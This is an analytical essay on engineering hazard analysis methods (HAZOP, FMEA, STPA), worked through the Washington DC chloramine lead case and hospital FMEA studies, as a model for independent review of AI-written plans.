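# Independent hazard analysis as a model for reviewing AI plans

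## Separate hazard analysis in engineering, and the proposal to review AI plans the same way

Hazard analysis is a systematic search of a design or plan for hazards, their causes and their consequences. Engineers do it for chemical plants, spacecraft, oil platforms and weapons, preferably before anything is built. People who did not make the design often run the search or take part in it. Some proposals for safe AI would use the same arrangement. One system would write a plan, and a separate reviewer would work out its possible consequences before anyone carried it out.

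One of the most widely used methods, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), dates from 1963, when three people at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, met three days a week for four months to study the design of a new phenol plant. They began with a technique called critical examination, looking for alternatives to the design. According to OilfieldWiki's *Hazard and operability study*, which takes its history from the ICI safety adviser Trevor Kletz, they then looked instead for deviations, or ways the plant might depart from what its designers intended.

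Someone who asks for alternatives ends up with another design, while someone who asks about deviations takes the existing design and works out what happens when a pipe carries nothing, carries too much, or flows backwards. According to the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, safety reviews at the time relied on construction codes and the record of past events. HAZOP gave engineers a way to look for accidents that had not happened yet.

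### Competing accounts of HAZOP's origin

Most accounts include the phenol plant, but they differ on the date and on who gets the credit. The Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016) gives the same team of three and the same four months, but dates the work only to the "early 1960s". Flavell-While's profile *Trevor Kletz*, first published in 2012, credits Ken Gee, an ICI production manager, with deciding to apply critical examination to the phenol design. It also corrects the common belief that Kletz invented HAZOP. Kletz wrote that he was too busy running existing plants to take much interest in the new one, and became an advocate later.

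Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, gives a different date and credits different people. He puts HAZOP's "seeds" in 1964 and the start of HAZOP proper in 1968, when Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial of the full method on a boiler plant. (Crawley and OilfieldWiki date the phenol study a year apart, though both cite Kletz's memoir.) Crawley traces HAZOP to method study, which breaks a job into steps and challenges each one. Lihou (1990), in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, also traces it to method study, but points to a paper by Elliott and Owen of ICI's Mond Division, who proposed structured questions (what, how, when, where and why) and suggested using them in hazard surveys.

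These accounts can be reconciled. The phenol study was probably the first recognisable HAZOP, but the procedure that other companies later copied took several more years to settle. ICI's reasons for developing the technique matter more to the AI proposal than the names do. Crawley describes a series of commercial embarrassments as ICI scaled up its plants. One plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of start-up. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, adds that ICI had examined the review techniques in use around the company and found that their quality depended too heavily on who was on the team. ICI asked its method study experts for a formal technique that ordinary project engineers could use.

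HAZOP spread after the Flixborough disaster of 1974, in which an explosion at a British chemical plant killed 28 people. ICI tutors began teaching courses for people outside the company that year, and SCI reports that the first was fully booked. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide to the method in 1977. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, records that by the early 1990s British regulators expected offshore operators to use HAZOP for part of the hazard identification in their safety cases.

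### What the early studies found, and who was in the room

Flavell-While writes that the phenol team discovered many potential hazards and operating problems "that would not have been foreseen otherwise". This strong claim has little support, because she doesn't list the problems and nobody reviewed the same plant without the method for comparison.

Crawley gives a more specific case, a 1984 HAZOP of drilling on the Clyde oil platform. The study considered the mud-gas degasser, a simple vessel that releases gas from the returning drilling mud. Projects often treat it as an off-the-shelf part. The team saw that a large rush of gas could blow out the vessel's liquid seal, and the project deepened the seal to suit the well. Deepwater Horizon, the rig lost at the Macondo well in 2010, had an off-the-shelf degasser, and gas blew out its seal and escaped into the drilling area. Crawley co-wrote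 papers on another of Clyde's design changes, so this is probably an insider's account, and a single success doesn't show how often such studies succeed. Still, the example is relevant because a structured search found a serious hazard in time to fix it, in a part that designers tended not to think about.

It is less clear that these reviews worked because the analysts were separate from the designers. The classical HAZOP team, as Rushton and colleagues describe it, has an independent leader skilled in the technique, but it also includes the designer or someone from the design team to explain details and answer questions. HAZOP is therefore only partly separate from design. According to the Ministry of Defence, ICI's complaint was that reviews depended on having the right people, and its remedy was a procedure. One could read the Clyde result as proof that outsiders see what insiders overlook,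 or equally as a sign that anyone, including a designer, sees more when required to go through every item and every deviation.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The other long-established method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from parts instead of deviations. For each component or step, the analyst lists how it can fail and traces the effects. A longer version, FMECA, also ranks failures by "criticality", which combines how bad a failure would be with how often it is likely to happen.

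FMEA is usually traced to a US military procedure, MIL-P-1629, dated 9 November 1949. The document itself is hard to find. In *History of FMEA*, a thread on a forum for quality engineers, Jimmy123 repeated the title and date and asked whether anyone had seen it; one reply reported that a quick search had turned up nothing. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, accepts 1949 but warns that writers disagree about both the year and the organisation. Some credit the Ford Motor Company in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using FMEA before then. Even the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a handbook from a centre sponsored by the Department of Defense, says that NASA developed the technique for space hardware.

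The best-documented text is MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Its cover lists the two standards it replaced, from 1974 and 1977, but no document from 1949. This is weak evidence against the 1949 date, since a cover lists only immediate predecessors. The number 1629, shared with the reported 1949 document, suggests that the later standard descends from it. A US military origin in 1949 is therefore plausible, though the support for it is largely sources repeating the claim.

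FMEA is even less definite than HAZOP about whether analysts should be separate from the designers. The Reliability Analysis Center allows a design engineer, a reliability engineer, an independent evaluator or some combination of them to perform the analysis, provided they thoroughly understand the system. The 1980 standard goes further and treats distance from the designers as a fault. Its foreword says that probably the greatest criticism of FMEA was that it had done little to improve designs, and attributes this to late timing and the "isolated performance" of analyses that never fed into the design process.

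Independent design review is the examination of a design by people or bodies not responsible for producing it. It does not require a particular method, so a reviewer may use HAZOP, FMEA or no formal method.

NASA's Space Shuttle programme provides a strict example of separate hazard analysis. *Independent Orbiter Assessment* (Odonnell and Weissinger, 1988) describes how analysts listed the possible failures of the orbiter's landing and deceleration hardware without relying on NASA's existing results, "to preserve independence", so that the assessment could compare the two analyses. In a case covered by another report from the same assessment, NASA had 23 failure analyses and 13 critical items, and the independent analysts agreed with NASA on every critical item but added none. That confirmation has some value, but the argument for reviewing AI plans needs cases in which separate analysts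 found hazards that the first analysis had missed.

### The terms

In an example from ASEMS Online, a tanker pumps fuel oil through a hose into another ship's tank at 500 litres a minute.

The *design intent* is what a part of a design, or a step of a plan, is supposed to do. In this example, it is to move fuel from the tanker to the ship. A *deviation* is a departure from the design intent, such as reverse flow, which can happen when the crew disconnects the hose and fuel siphons back out of the ship's pipe. A *hazard*, such as fuel on the deck, is a state or event that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A *consequence* is whatever follows from an event or action, which here could be a fire, oil in the sea or a splashed operator. The recommendation from the analysis is a non-return valve, which lets fuel flow in only one direction.

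Suppose an AI had written the refuelling procedure: connect the hose, open the valves, start the pump, stop it when the tank is full, and disconnect. The AI is the *planner*, the system that writes the plan. The *reviewer* is the person, team or AI that examines the plan's consequences before anyone carries it out. To foresee the siphoning, the reviewer needs a *world model*, which is whatever a person or system uses to predict the results of an action. A deckhand's experience of hoses and a computer simulation of the pipework are both world models.

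### The proposal and its four steps

Under the proposal, an AI would write plans without having to work out their effects, and a separate reviewer would examine those effects before anyone acts. This is part of a wider debate about "tool AI", which supplies answers or plans and leaves the action to people. Part of the proposal's appeal is that a planner that does not know in detail how people and institutions will respond should be less able to steer them towards ends nobody asked for. The refuelling planner could have assembled its steps from old manuals without knowing anything about siphons, which the proposal treats as acceptable because the reviewer is responsible for foreseeing the spill.

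At first sight, the step from analysing hardware to analysing plans seems small, since engineers have applied HAZOP to written procedures as well as to pipes and vessels. Crawley describes one such study in the 2015 edition of the industry's best-practice guide. The study followed a fatal accident at a plant where a written procedure controlled the rate and order of chemical additions. One unexpected conclusion was that the original procedure was dangerous.

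The argument for carrying the engineering practice over to AI runs as follows.

1. Hazard analysis finds serious consequences that designers did not look for. This fails if the analyses mostly repeat what designers already knew, or miss so many serious hazards that nobody could safely rely on them.
2. Hazard analysis finds these consequences because the analysts are separate from the designers. This fails if the credit belongs to something else, such as the method, the extra hours or the designers' own answers in the meeting.
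3. Reviewers can examine an AI plan as they would examine a design. This fails if AI plans are too vague, too long or too changeable for a reviewer to tell what carrying them out would involve.
4. Therefore the planner need not predict what its plan will do. This fails if a planner cannot write a plan worth reviewing without making many of the same predictions first.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that a separate reviewer can add predictions that the designer lacked, not that the designer could have worked without making any. ICI's engineers had presumably worked out that their plant would make phenol before three people spent four months studying how it might fail to do so. Crawley says that a HAZOP is an audit, not a problem-solving exercise, and that the project team should have dealt with the major problems before the HAZOP begins.

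## How HAZOP, FMEA and STPA trace consequences

The three methods are easiest to compare on a real plan. In 2000 the body that treats Washington DC's drinking water switched the disinfectant in the city's mains from chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. Lead levels at many taps then rose. People wrote this plan, but it can stand in for one an AI might draft. It was short and achieved its good purpose, and the harm came from an effect that its writers apparently did not expect.

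### Washington's change of disinfectant

*District of Columbia's Drinking Water* (2005), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, explains that several parties shared responsibility for the city's water. The US Army Corps of Engineers runs the Washington Aqueduct, which treats river water and sells it to the city's Water and Sewer Authority (WASA, now DC Water). WASA delivers the water and tests samples from people's taps. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees both. A service line joins each house to the main in the street, and the homeowner owns the part on private land.

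The Aqueduct made the change because chlorine reacts with organic matter in water to form by-products such as trihalomethanes, and chloramine forms fewer of them. EPA had tightened its limits on these by-products because long exposure to high concentrations may cause cancer. DC Water (2001) told customers that free chlorine was still the primary disinfectant, and that chloramine had protected the water in the distribution system since 1 November 2000.

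EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007), which an engineering contractor prepared, attributes the lead to a combination of factors. Old lead service lines have a mineral crust, or scale, on the inside. In the mid-1990s the Aqueduct had raised its chlorine dose to control bacteria, and the strong chlorine probably turned much of this scale into lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves. After the switch to chloramine, a weaker oxidant, the lead dioxide probably changed into other lead compounds, which dissolve more easily when the water's pH is low. Washington's pH swung between about 7.0 and 8.9, and EPA had allowed a lower minimum from July 2000.

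EPA writes "likely" at nearly every link in this chain, and adds that not every system with lead in its plumbing should expect the same result. The best evidence that chloramine was to blame comes from spring 2004, when the Aqueduct went back to free chlorine for about five weeks. WASA (2004) said a preliminary analysis of samples from those weeks pointed to chloramine as the main cause. This is stronger evidence than the timing of the original rise, because lead levels seem to have responded when the disinfectant changed back.

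*Lead* (Adler, 2004) gives an estimate that 18% of about 130,000 residences had lead lines. WASA tested 4,613 homes with lead lines in fiscal year 2003, and GAO reports that 3,372 of them exceeded 15 parts per billion (ppb). That is EPA's "action level", and a utility must respond when more than a tenth of its samples exceed it. *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) reports that hundreds of homes had more than 300 ppb. It also describes a study of blood tests by Marc Edwards, an environmental engineer, and Dana Best, a paediatrician. Edwards concluded that the lead had affected at least "many hundreds of kids", although earlier studies had found no such link.

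### A HAZOP of the new equipment

The original kind of HAZOP starts from drawings. For the switch to chloramine, the team would have needed piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show the pipes, valves and sensors, as well as equipment data sheets, safety data on the chemicals and draft operating instructions. Teams usually meet once the detailed design is complete. Rausand (2005), in *HAZOP*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, calls this timing a compromise because an earlier study could influence the design more, but the team needs a fairly complete design to study.

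The team divides the plant into sections and then into *nodes*, such as a pipe, a pump or a tank, where it can state what should happen. It writes down this design intent for a node, then picks a parameter, such as flow, pressure or temperature, and combines it with each guide word in turn.

HAZOP uses seven basic guide words. "No" means none of the intent happens, and "part of" means only some of it does. "More" and "less" refer to quantities. "As well as" means something additional happens, "reverse" means the opposite happens, and "other than" means something else happens instead. Five parameters and seven guide words give 35 combinations for a single node, but the team skips meaningless ones, such as reverse temperature.

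Suppose the node is the pipe that feeds ammonia into the chlorinated water. Its intent is to deliver ammonia at a set rate, so that the chlorine left in the water becomes chloramine. The team combines "no" and "flow" to get the deviation "no flow". It then lists possible causes, such as a stopped pump, a closed valve or a blockage, and works out what would follow. Without ammonia, the water would leave the works with free chlorine in it, which would go on forming by-products.

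Next the team lists the existing safeguards, such as an analyser that sounds an alarm when the chlorine reading is wrong. If these seem too weak, the team records an action and the name of the person who must carry it out. It then works through "more flow" and the remaining deviations at that node before moving to the next node.

Rausand also has the team consider each node in start-up, routine shutdown, emergency shutdown and other modes of operation. Rushton and colleagues found that offshore companies handled these modes unevenly, even though such modes are likely to be more dangerous than normal running. They also noticed that the same fault tends to come up several times under different guide words. The repetition gives the team a second chance to spot the fault, but it makes the meetings tedious, and people suggest fewer causes when they are bored.

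### A HAZOP of the procedure

The version of HAZOP for written procedures suits a plan better, since a plan is a sequence of steps. The team breaks the procedure into steps and states the intention and boundary conditions of each, meaning its purpose and the circumstances in which it takes place. The team then applies the guide words to both. For industrial processes that run in batches, ASEMS Online also requires the team to know the state of the equipment at every step, the condition for moving to the next step, and whether an alarm sounds if a step takes too long.

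Procedures also need guide words about order and timing, such as "early", "late", "before" and "after". Rausand gives a further list, adapted from work by B. Kirwan, which includes "unclear", "step omitted", "incorrect information" and "interference effects from others". It also includes "wrong action", which applies when the procedure specifies the wrong thing to do. With most guide words, the team takes the intention as given and looks for ways events might depart from it, but "wrong action" lets the team question the intention.

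In simplified form, the Washington plan is to disinfect the water with chlorine at the treatment works, add ammonia, send the water through the city, and check it at the taps. The worksheet below covers part of this plan. Its equipment and actions are illustrative, and its rows about lead rely heavily on hindsight.

| Step and intent | Guide word and deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
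|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add ammonia, to turn leftover chlorine into chloramine | *No*: no ammonia enters the water | Pump stops; valve stays shut | Free chlorine goes on forming by-products | Chlorine analyser with alarm | Install a standby pump |
| Add ammonia, as above | *More*: too much ammonia enters the water | Dosing fault | Bacteria in the mains feed on the surplus; pH may fall and corrosion increase | Ammonia readings at the outlet | Add an alarm for the ratio of ammonia to chlorine |
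| Send the water through the city, to carry disinfectant to every tap | *As well as*: the water also picks up lead | New water chemistry changes the scale in lead service lines | Residents drink lead | pH control; tap samples | Test old lead pipe in chloraminated water before the switch |
| Check the taps, to find any rise in lead quickly | *Late*: a rise goes unnoticed for months | Sampling covers 50 homes once a year | Residents go on drinking lead | None beyond the legal minimum | Sample more homes, every month, after the switch |

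### Where the drawings of the works end

A study confined to drawings of the treatment works, however careful, would have produced the two rows about ammonia and nothing about lead. The nodes on those drawings are tanks, pumps and dosing lines, and the last node is the outlet to the mains. Lead generally enters the water after that point. According to GAO, it seldom comes from rivers or lakes and enters mainly through corrosion in the distribution system and household plumbing.

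Drawings of the whole city would have been hard to assemble. In September 2004, nearly four years after the switch, WASA had a list of 23,637 lead service lines and did not know what another 31,380 lines were made of.

Even complete drawings would have solved only part of the problem, because the harm didn't depend on any deviation at the works. The Aqueduct could have added exactly the right amount of ammonia at the right time, and the lead would still have dissolved. HAZOP teams look for departures from the design intent, but here the intended water was the hazard. The row about lead enters the worksheet under the guide word "as well as", which in principle covers anything else that might happen. Rushton and colleagues remark that such catch-all guide words are hard to apply fully. In practice, someone on the team has to be thinking about pipes already to add that row.

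### FMEA and the risk priority number

An FMEA of the new equipment would list the ammonia pump, which could stop, run slow, run fast or leak. The analyst would trace the effects of each failure mode from the pump to the treated water and then to the customer. An FMEA mostly works forward from a failure, while a HAZOP team starts with a deviation and works back to its causes as well as forward to its consequences.

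Service lines could go on the list too. Their obvious failure modes are leaking, bursting and blocking. A pipe can shed lead without doing any of these, while still delivering water at the usual pressure. The analyst will count this as a failure only if they have defined the pipe's function as delivering water that is fit to drink and know that the water can dissolve the pipe.

In one widely used version of FMEA, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time). The team multiplies the three scores to get the *risk priority number*, and usually deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

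The scores below are invented, but a team in 2000 could easily have chosen something like them.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead dissolves from service lines | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| Ammonia dose drifts from its set value | 4 | 7 | 6 | 168 |

The drifting dose ranks higher, so a team working in rank order would fix the dosing equipment before looking into a rare failure that could poison children.

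Critics object that the scores are *ordinal*, meaning they show order but don't measure the distances between ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplying the scores treats it as if it were.

The choice of scale can reverse the ranking. Suppose each step on all three scales stood for a tenfold difference. The lead failure would be 100,000 times as severe as the drifting dose (five steps higher) but 100,000 times as rare (five steps lower), so these differences would cancel out. It would also be 1,000 times as likely to escape notice, making it 1,000 times as serious overall. The lead failure would rank far above the drifting dose instead of slightly below it, even though the order of the scores within each column hasn't changed.

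Multiplying the scores also obscures important differences. A failure scored 9 × 9 × 2 has the same product as the lead failure, 162, even though it is frequent and easy to notice while the lead failure is rare and hard to notice. The thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products.

It is reasonable to use the risk priority number as a rough aid to sorting and still examine every severe failure, whatever its score, but a team that does so is already overriding the number. The FMEA handbook that the American and German car industries published jointly in 2019 replaced the number with a table of priorities that gives most weight to severity.

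The main error in the Washington analysis was the occurrence score of 2, which reflected a belief that lead release was unlikely. Better arithmetic would not have corrected it. With hindsight, the score should have been close to 10, and a 10 would have raised the overall score to 810 and put the lead failure at the top of almost any list. To score occurrence correctly, the team would have needed to understand the mineral scale inside the pipes.

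### STPA, when no component fails

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every part works. In their handbook on the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a day when rental cars brought the Washington State ferries to a standstill. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as parked cars do on a ferry. The devices worked as intended, but the ferries had to wait for tow trucks.

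Leveson and Thomas argue that the older methods handle such cases poorly because analysts divide a system into parts or chains of events and look for what goes wrong in each. STPA, which has four steps, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts examine who or what acts on the system, what information those actions are based on, and what limits apply to them.

**Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as harm to residents' health, and then the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. They want hazards to describe the whole system, so "pump failure" is a cause rather than a hazard. Each hazard is then turned into a constraint, which says roughly that the hazard must not occur. For Washington, a hazard might be "the water dissolves lead from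 the pipes it passes through", and the constraint would be that it must not.

The analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers can at least partly control. In their example, a nuclear power station's engineers cannot control the wind or the location of a nearby city, but they can control the release of radioactive material. Under this rule, the service lines would probably have fallen outside the Aqueduct engineers' system, since WASA and the homeowners owned them. But the engineers controlled the water's chemistry, and a worst-case environment for that water includes lead pipes. STPA can therefore lead analysts to consider the pipes even if they are outside the system, provided that someone thinks of lead pipes as part of the worst case.

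The analysts **model the control structure** by drawing a diagram of controllers and the things they control, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. In Washington, EPA would be at the top, setting limits on by-products and requirements for corrosion control. The Aqueduct would be below it, choosing the disinfectant and the pH. The pipes and taps would be at the bottom, and the main feedback would be the lead test results from the taps.

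Each controller also has a *process model*, or world model, which is its beliefs about what it controls. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the diagram sometimes reveals a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose safe actions. The Washington diagram would have shown that the Aqueduct chose the water chemistry while WASA collected the lead samples.

To find **unsafe control actions**, the analysts ask of every command whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the Washington plan, the important case is giving the command, because adding ammonia as planned is unsafe if the pipes hold a scale that only strong chlorine keeps stable. A HAZOP team would have needed the guide word "as well as" or "wrong action" to find this hazard, whereas STPA requires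 analysts to consider what happens when each command is carried out correctly.

The analysts write scenarios to explain how the unsafe action could come about. In one, the Aqueduct adds ammonia because its process model is wrong. Its staff believe that pH control is enough to keep lead out of the water. In another, lead rises after the switch and nobody corrects the mistake because the feedback arrives late or not at all.

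Something close to both scenarios happened. This could have happened without any equipment failing at the works, and the plan achieved its purpose. EPA reports that trihalomethanes fell from a high quarterly average of 84 ppb in 1999 to 46 ppb in 2006.

The feedback, however, did fail. In February 2000, nine months before the switch, EPA had reduced the required lead sampling to 50 homes once a year. WASA reported acceptable results for the year from July 2000. EPA reviewed those results in 2004, found that WASA had left some samples out of its calculation, and concluded that lead had exceeded the action level during that period. DC Water's *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results* nevertheless dates the problem from June 2002. WASA first officially reported high lead in August 2002, and the EPA record of that report gives a 90th percentile of 75 ppb across 53 homes, five times the action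 level. Most residents learned of the problem from the news in January 2004. The most useful result of an STPA done in 2000 might therefore have been a routine recommendation to take more samples after changing the water.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They also say that it can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development. These claims should carry limited weight until someone measures what each method misses, because Leveson invented STPA and the handbook cites only workshop presentations for the comparisons. The Washington case also gives reason to doubt the claim about unknown unknowns. STPA would have led the analysts to ask when adding ammonia is unsafe, but they would still have needed to know about the scale to answer.

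### What the analysts would have needed to know

If applied generously, any of the three methods could have led a team in 2000 to ask something like "What will this water do to the pipes?" The methods prompt such questions, but the team has to answer them from its own knowledge or from the sources it consults, and in 2000 the standard answer was probably wrong.

EPA wrote its 1991 rules on lead on the assumption that the scale in lead pipes consists of ordinary lead compounds, whose tendency to dissolve depends on pH. The reference list of EPA's 2007 study includes a conference paper by Michael Schock and colleagues from 2001, the year after Washington's switch. It describes the other form of lead, the one in lead dioxide, as a "hitherto unrecognized" control on lead in tap water. A team of good water chemists could have reached the row about lead, written "pH control continues, no significant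 effect expected", and moved on with a worksheet that looked complete. Rushton and colleagues warn that even a team that considers a very full set of deviations may fail to recognise a cause or a consequence.

At least one clue suggested that something else was protecting the pipes, though it is much easier to see in hindsight. The pH of Washington's water sometimes fell too low for good lead control under the standard theory, yet the city met the action level from 1994 until the switch.

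A team could also have caught the problem without knowing about lead dioxide. In Rausand's flow chart, the team can answer the question "any hazards or operating problems?" with yes, no or *not sure*, and if it is not sure, it gets more information. In Washington, this could have meant putting lengths of old service line in chloraminated water and measuring the lead. EPA now similarly advises utilities to study corrosion control before they introduce chloramine.

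Still, to raise the right doubt in this case, a team would have needed to know that a change in treatment can disturb old deposits in pipes. Renner's article describes several examples. In Greenville and Durham, in North Carolina, investigators eventually traced lead poisoning in two children to a new chemical for clearing cloudy water, which had made the water corrode lead solder. At a public housing development in Maine, a system for removing arsenic raised lead levels at the tap above 1,000 ppb. Anyone familiar with these cases would ask about lead whenever a utility proposed to change its treatment, whichever method they were using and possibly without one.

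An AI reviewer would probably have read about the Washington case in its training data. Given the plan today, it could well name the lead pipes straight away, which would help the next city that wanted to switch. But this would be poor evidence that it could foresee an effect nobody had yet described, as a reviewer of the original plan would have had to do.

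## How much hazard analyses miss, whether done by people or by language models

The Washington case shows that a careful team could have missed a serious hazard, but one case cannot show how often this happens. Step 1 of the argument for separate review is that hazard analysis finds serious consequences the designers did not look for, and it depends on how often teams miss such hazards.

A hazard analysis can fall short in three ways. It may leave out real hazards (a failure of *completeness*). Two competent teams may study the same design separately and produce different lists (a failure of *repeatability*). Or a team may list the right hazards but give the worst of them a low priority (a failure of *ranking*). In the invented FMEA scores for Washington, the lead failure was listed but ranked below a drifting ammonia dose.

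Completeness matters most for reviewing AI plans, and it is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody has a full list of the real hazards. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, Siddique (2026) argues that nobody can verify before a system enters use that an analysis contains every failure that could cause harm. New kinds of failure show up only in incidents, often years after the design is final.

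Researchers therefore need substitutes for the full list. Jouko Suokas used several in his dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, which tested HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis. Analysts studied the same object independently and in parallel. Suokas also compared each method's findings with those of other methods and with information on actual accidents. He said such tests were quite uncommon.

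### Two hospital teams and the same two antibiotics

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes a test of whether FMEA is repeatable. In 2009, two groups of staff from several professions carried out separate FMEAs at two large teaching hospitals in England. Both groups studied how the hospitals prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that require checks on their levels in the blood.

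The groups largely agreed about how the work was done. Both divided it into five main steps, and a researcher who spent two weeks following pharmacists around the wards mapped much the same process. But the groups disagreed about what could go wrong, with only 17 of the 50 possible failures each group listed appearing on both lists.

Together, the groups named 83 different failures. If all 83 were real, neither group found more than 60% of them, and each group's true share was lower if there were also failures that neither group found.

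A method ecologists use to count animals gives a rough idea of how many failures the two groups missed. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Here, 17 of the 50 failures the second group listed (34%) were already on the first group's list. If the second list was a fair sample of everything that could go wrong, the first group had found about 34% of the total. That puts the total at about 147, of which the two groups together found 56%.

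This estimate could be too low or too high. The groups worked for the same hospital trust, and some failures are easier to think of than others. Both facts would make the lists overlap more than independent samples would, so the real total could be well above 147. But the groups may also have described the same failure in different words or at different levels of detail, and counting it twice would make the estimate too high.

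The researchers also compared the lists with the trust's incident reports. They retrieved 52 incidents involving the two drugs from January 2006 to January 2009, and 22 of these fell within the scope of the FMEAs. Between them, the groups had foreseen the types of failure in 13 of the 22, but neither had listed the types in the other nine (41%). Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the database, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

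A missed dose is a surprising thing to leave out, because anyone who applied HAZOP's guide word "no" to the step "give the antibiotic" would have written it down almost at once. FMEA teams have to think of the failures themselves, and people who know a ward well may find missed doses too ordinary to mention, but this explanation is a guess. The example suggests that a more mechanical method would prevent some omissions with little effort, though probably not the one in Washington.

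The nine missed incidents belonged to only two types of failure. A list of failure types can be nearly complete and still leave out a large share of incidents, because one missing type may account for many of them.

The incident database is an imperfect standard, and 22 incidents is a small number. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* that hospital staff report few of their errors and that nurses file most of the reports. A nurse can easily notice a missed dose on a chart, so the database may overstate how common missed doses are compared with errors such as a doctor's mistaken choice of drug. The database also contains only past incidents, so it cannot show whether the groups missed a rare and fatal failure.

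Shebl and her co-authors also sent the results to 56 staff who had not joined the groups. Three replied, all senior doctors. One of them named important failures that the two groups had missed, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age. Three replies are too few to estimate how often outside reviewers would find such gaps.

The evidence on ranking is harder to interpret. The two groups scored the failures so differently that they would have tackled them in a different order. The groups expected most failures to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The groups also scored most failures between 5 and 7 out of 10 for severity, while the incident reports recorded no harm or minor harm.

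It isn't clear whether the FMEA teams or the people reporting incidents were right. Someone reporting an incident knows how it turned out, while an FMEA team imagines how badly it could turn out, and under-reporting would make failures look rarer than they are. Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two sets of scores. But they give a coefficient of 0.77 for probability, which is fairly high, so the test may have had too few pairs to detect a relationship. The study is much stronger evidence that teams miss failures than that they misrank the ones they identify.

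### Analyses that nobody carries out

Counting the omissions in finished worksheets leaves out analyses that were never finished. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues introduced FMEA to a Finnish hospital department for children and adolescents in 2024. During six months of testing, staff completed analyses for eight of the 19 processes that came up as possible subjects. Of the other 11 cases, seven failed because the participants had no time, three because the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary, and one because the unit was interested but found no suitable process.

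Nobody knows whether the 11 unexamined processes were dangerous. If one was, even a good method would have missed the danger, because nobody analysed the process. The eight completed analyses were small, with teams of three to six people spending two to four hours on each process. In all, the teams found 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. The researchers describe the number of failure modes as low compared with earlier studies.

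Lack of time is the problem an AI reviewer seems best able to solve, because it could examine every plan. But whoever runs it would still have to decide that every plan needs examining.

### What process engineers report

These methods are hard to apply in hospitals because so much depends on what people do. They might work better in chemical plants, for which engineers developed HAZOP. The evidence there is less quantitative and comes mostly from accident investigators and experienced practitioners.

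In *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, Kaszniak (2009) drew on the US Chemical Safety Board's investigations of serious chemical accidents to argue that companies kept misapplying hazard analysis techniques, which left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". An analysis is incomplete if it leaves a hazard undetected, while failing to appreciate a hazard is closer to ranking it wrongly.

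These cases cannot give a miss rate because the board investigates only plants where something went wrong. It does not visit a plant where a HAZOP team found a hazard and the company fixed it before an accident. A collection of accident reports will therefore contain many failed analyses, however good the average analysis is.

Pasman and Rogers advocate HAZOP and want to improve it, which gives their criticism in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks* some weight. They call the identification of accident scenarios an "Achilles heel" of risk assessment, and write that many accidents followed scenarios nobody had thought of during the analysis. In their view, a HAZOP cannot guarantee that the team has considered every possibility, however much effort the team puts in.

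Paul Baybutt, a process safety specialist, has catalogued the reasons hazard analyses miss hazards. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, published a summary of his critique that lists the limits of the guide words, the lack of guidance on finding causes, difficulty with chemical reactions, and the problem of multiple and compound deviations.

Compound deviations are hard to review because there are so many of them. A plant with 100 nodes and 35 combinations of parameter and guide word per node has 3,500 single deviations. A team can work through those in a few weeks if it skips the meaningless ones. But the same plant has about 6.1 million pairs of deviations. No team can discuss them all, so teams have to rely on someone noticing that two tolerable deviations would be dangerous together.

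Teams also find deviations but do not follow their consequences far enough. *PHAs common misses significant risks*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists ten common faults in process hazard analyses. One is to stop at the finding that a vessel will reach too high a pressure. Another is to overlook where a relief valve discharges, since what it releases to protect the vessel may go towards people. Other faults come after the analysis, such as rejecting the recommended actions without good reason or never following them up.

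Some practitioners attribute missed hazards to poor use of the method, not to the method itself. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, claims that the report of a well-done study includes the accidents that later occur. It says that scenarios are usually missed because clients did not agree to study start-up, shutdown and maintenance, although 70–80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operation.

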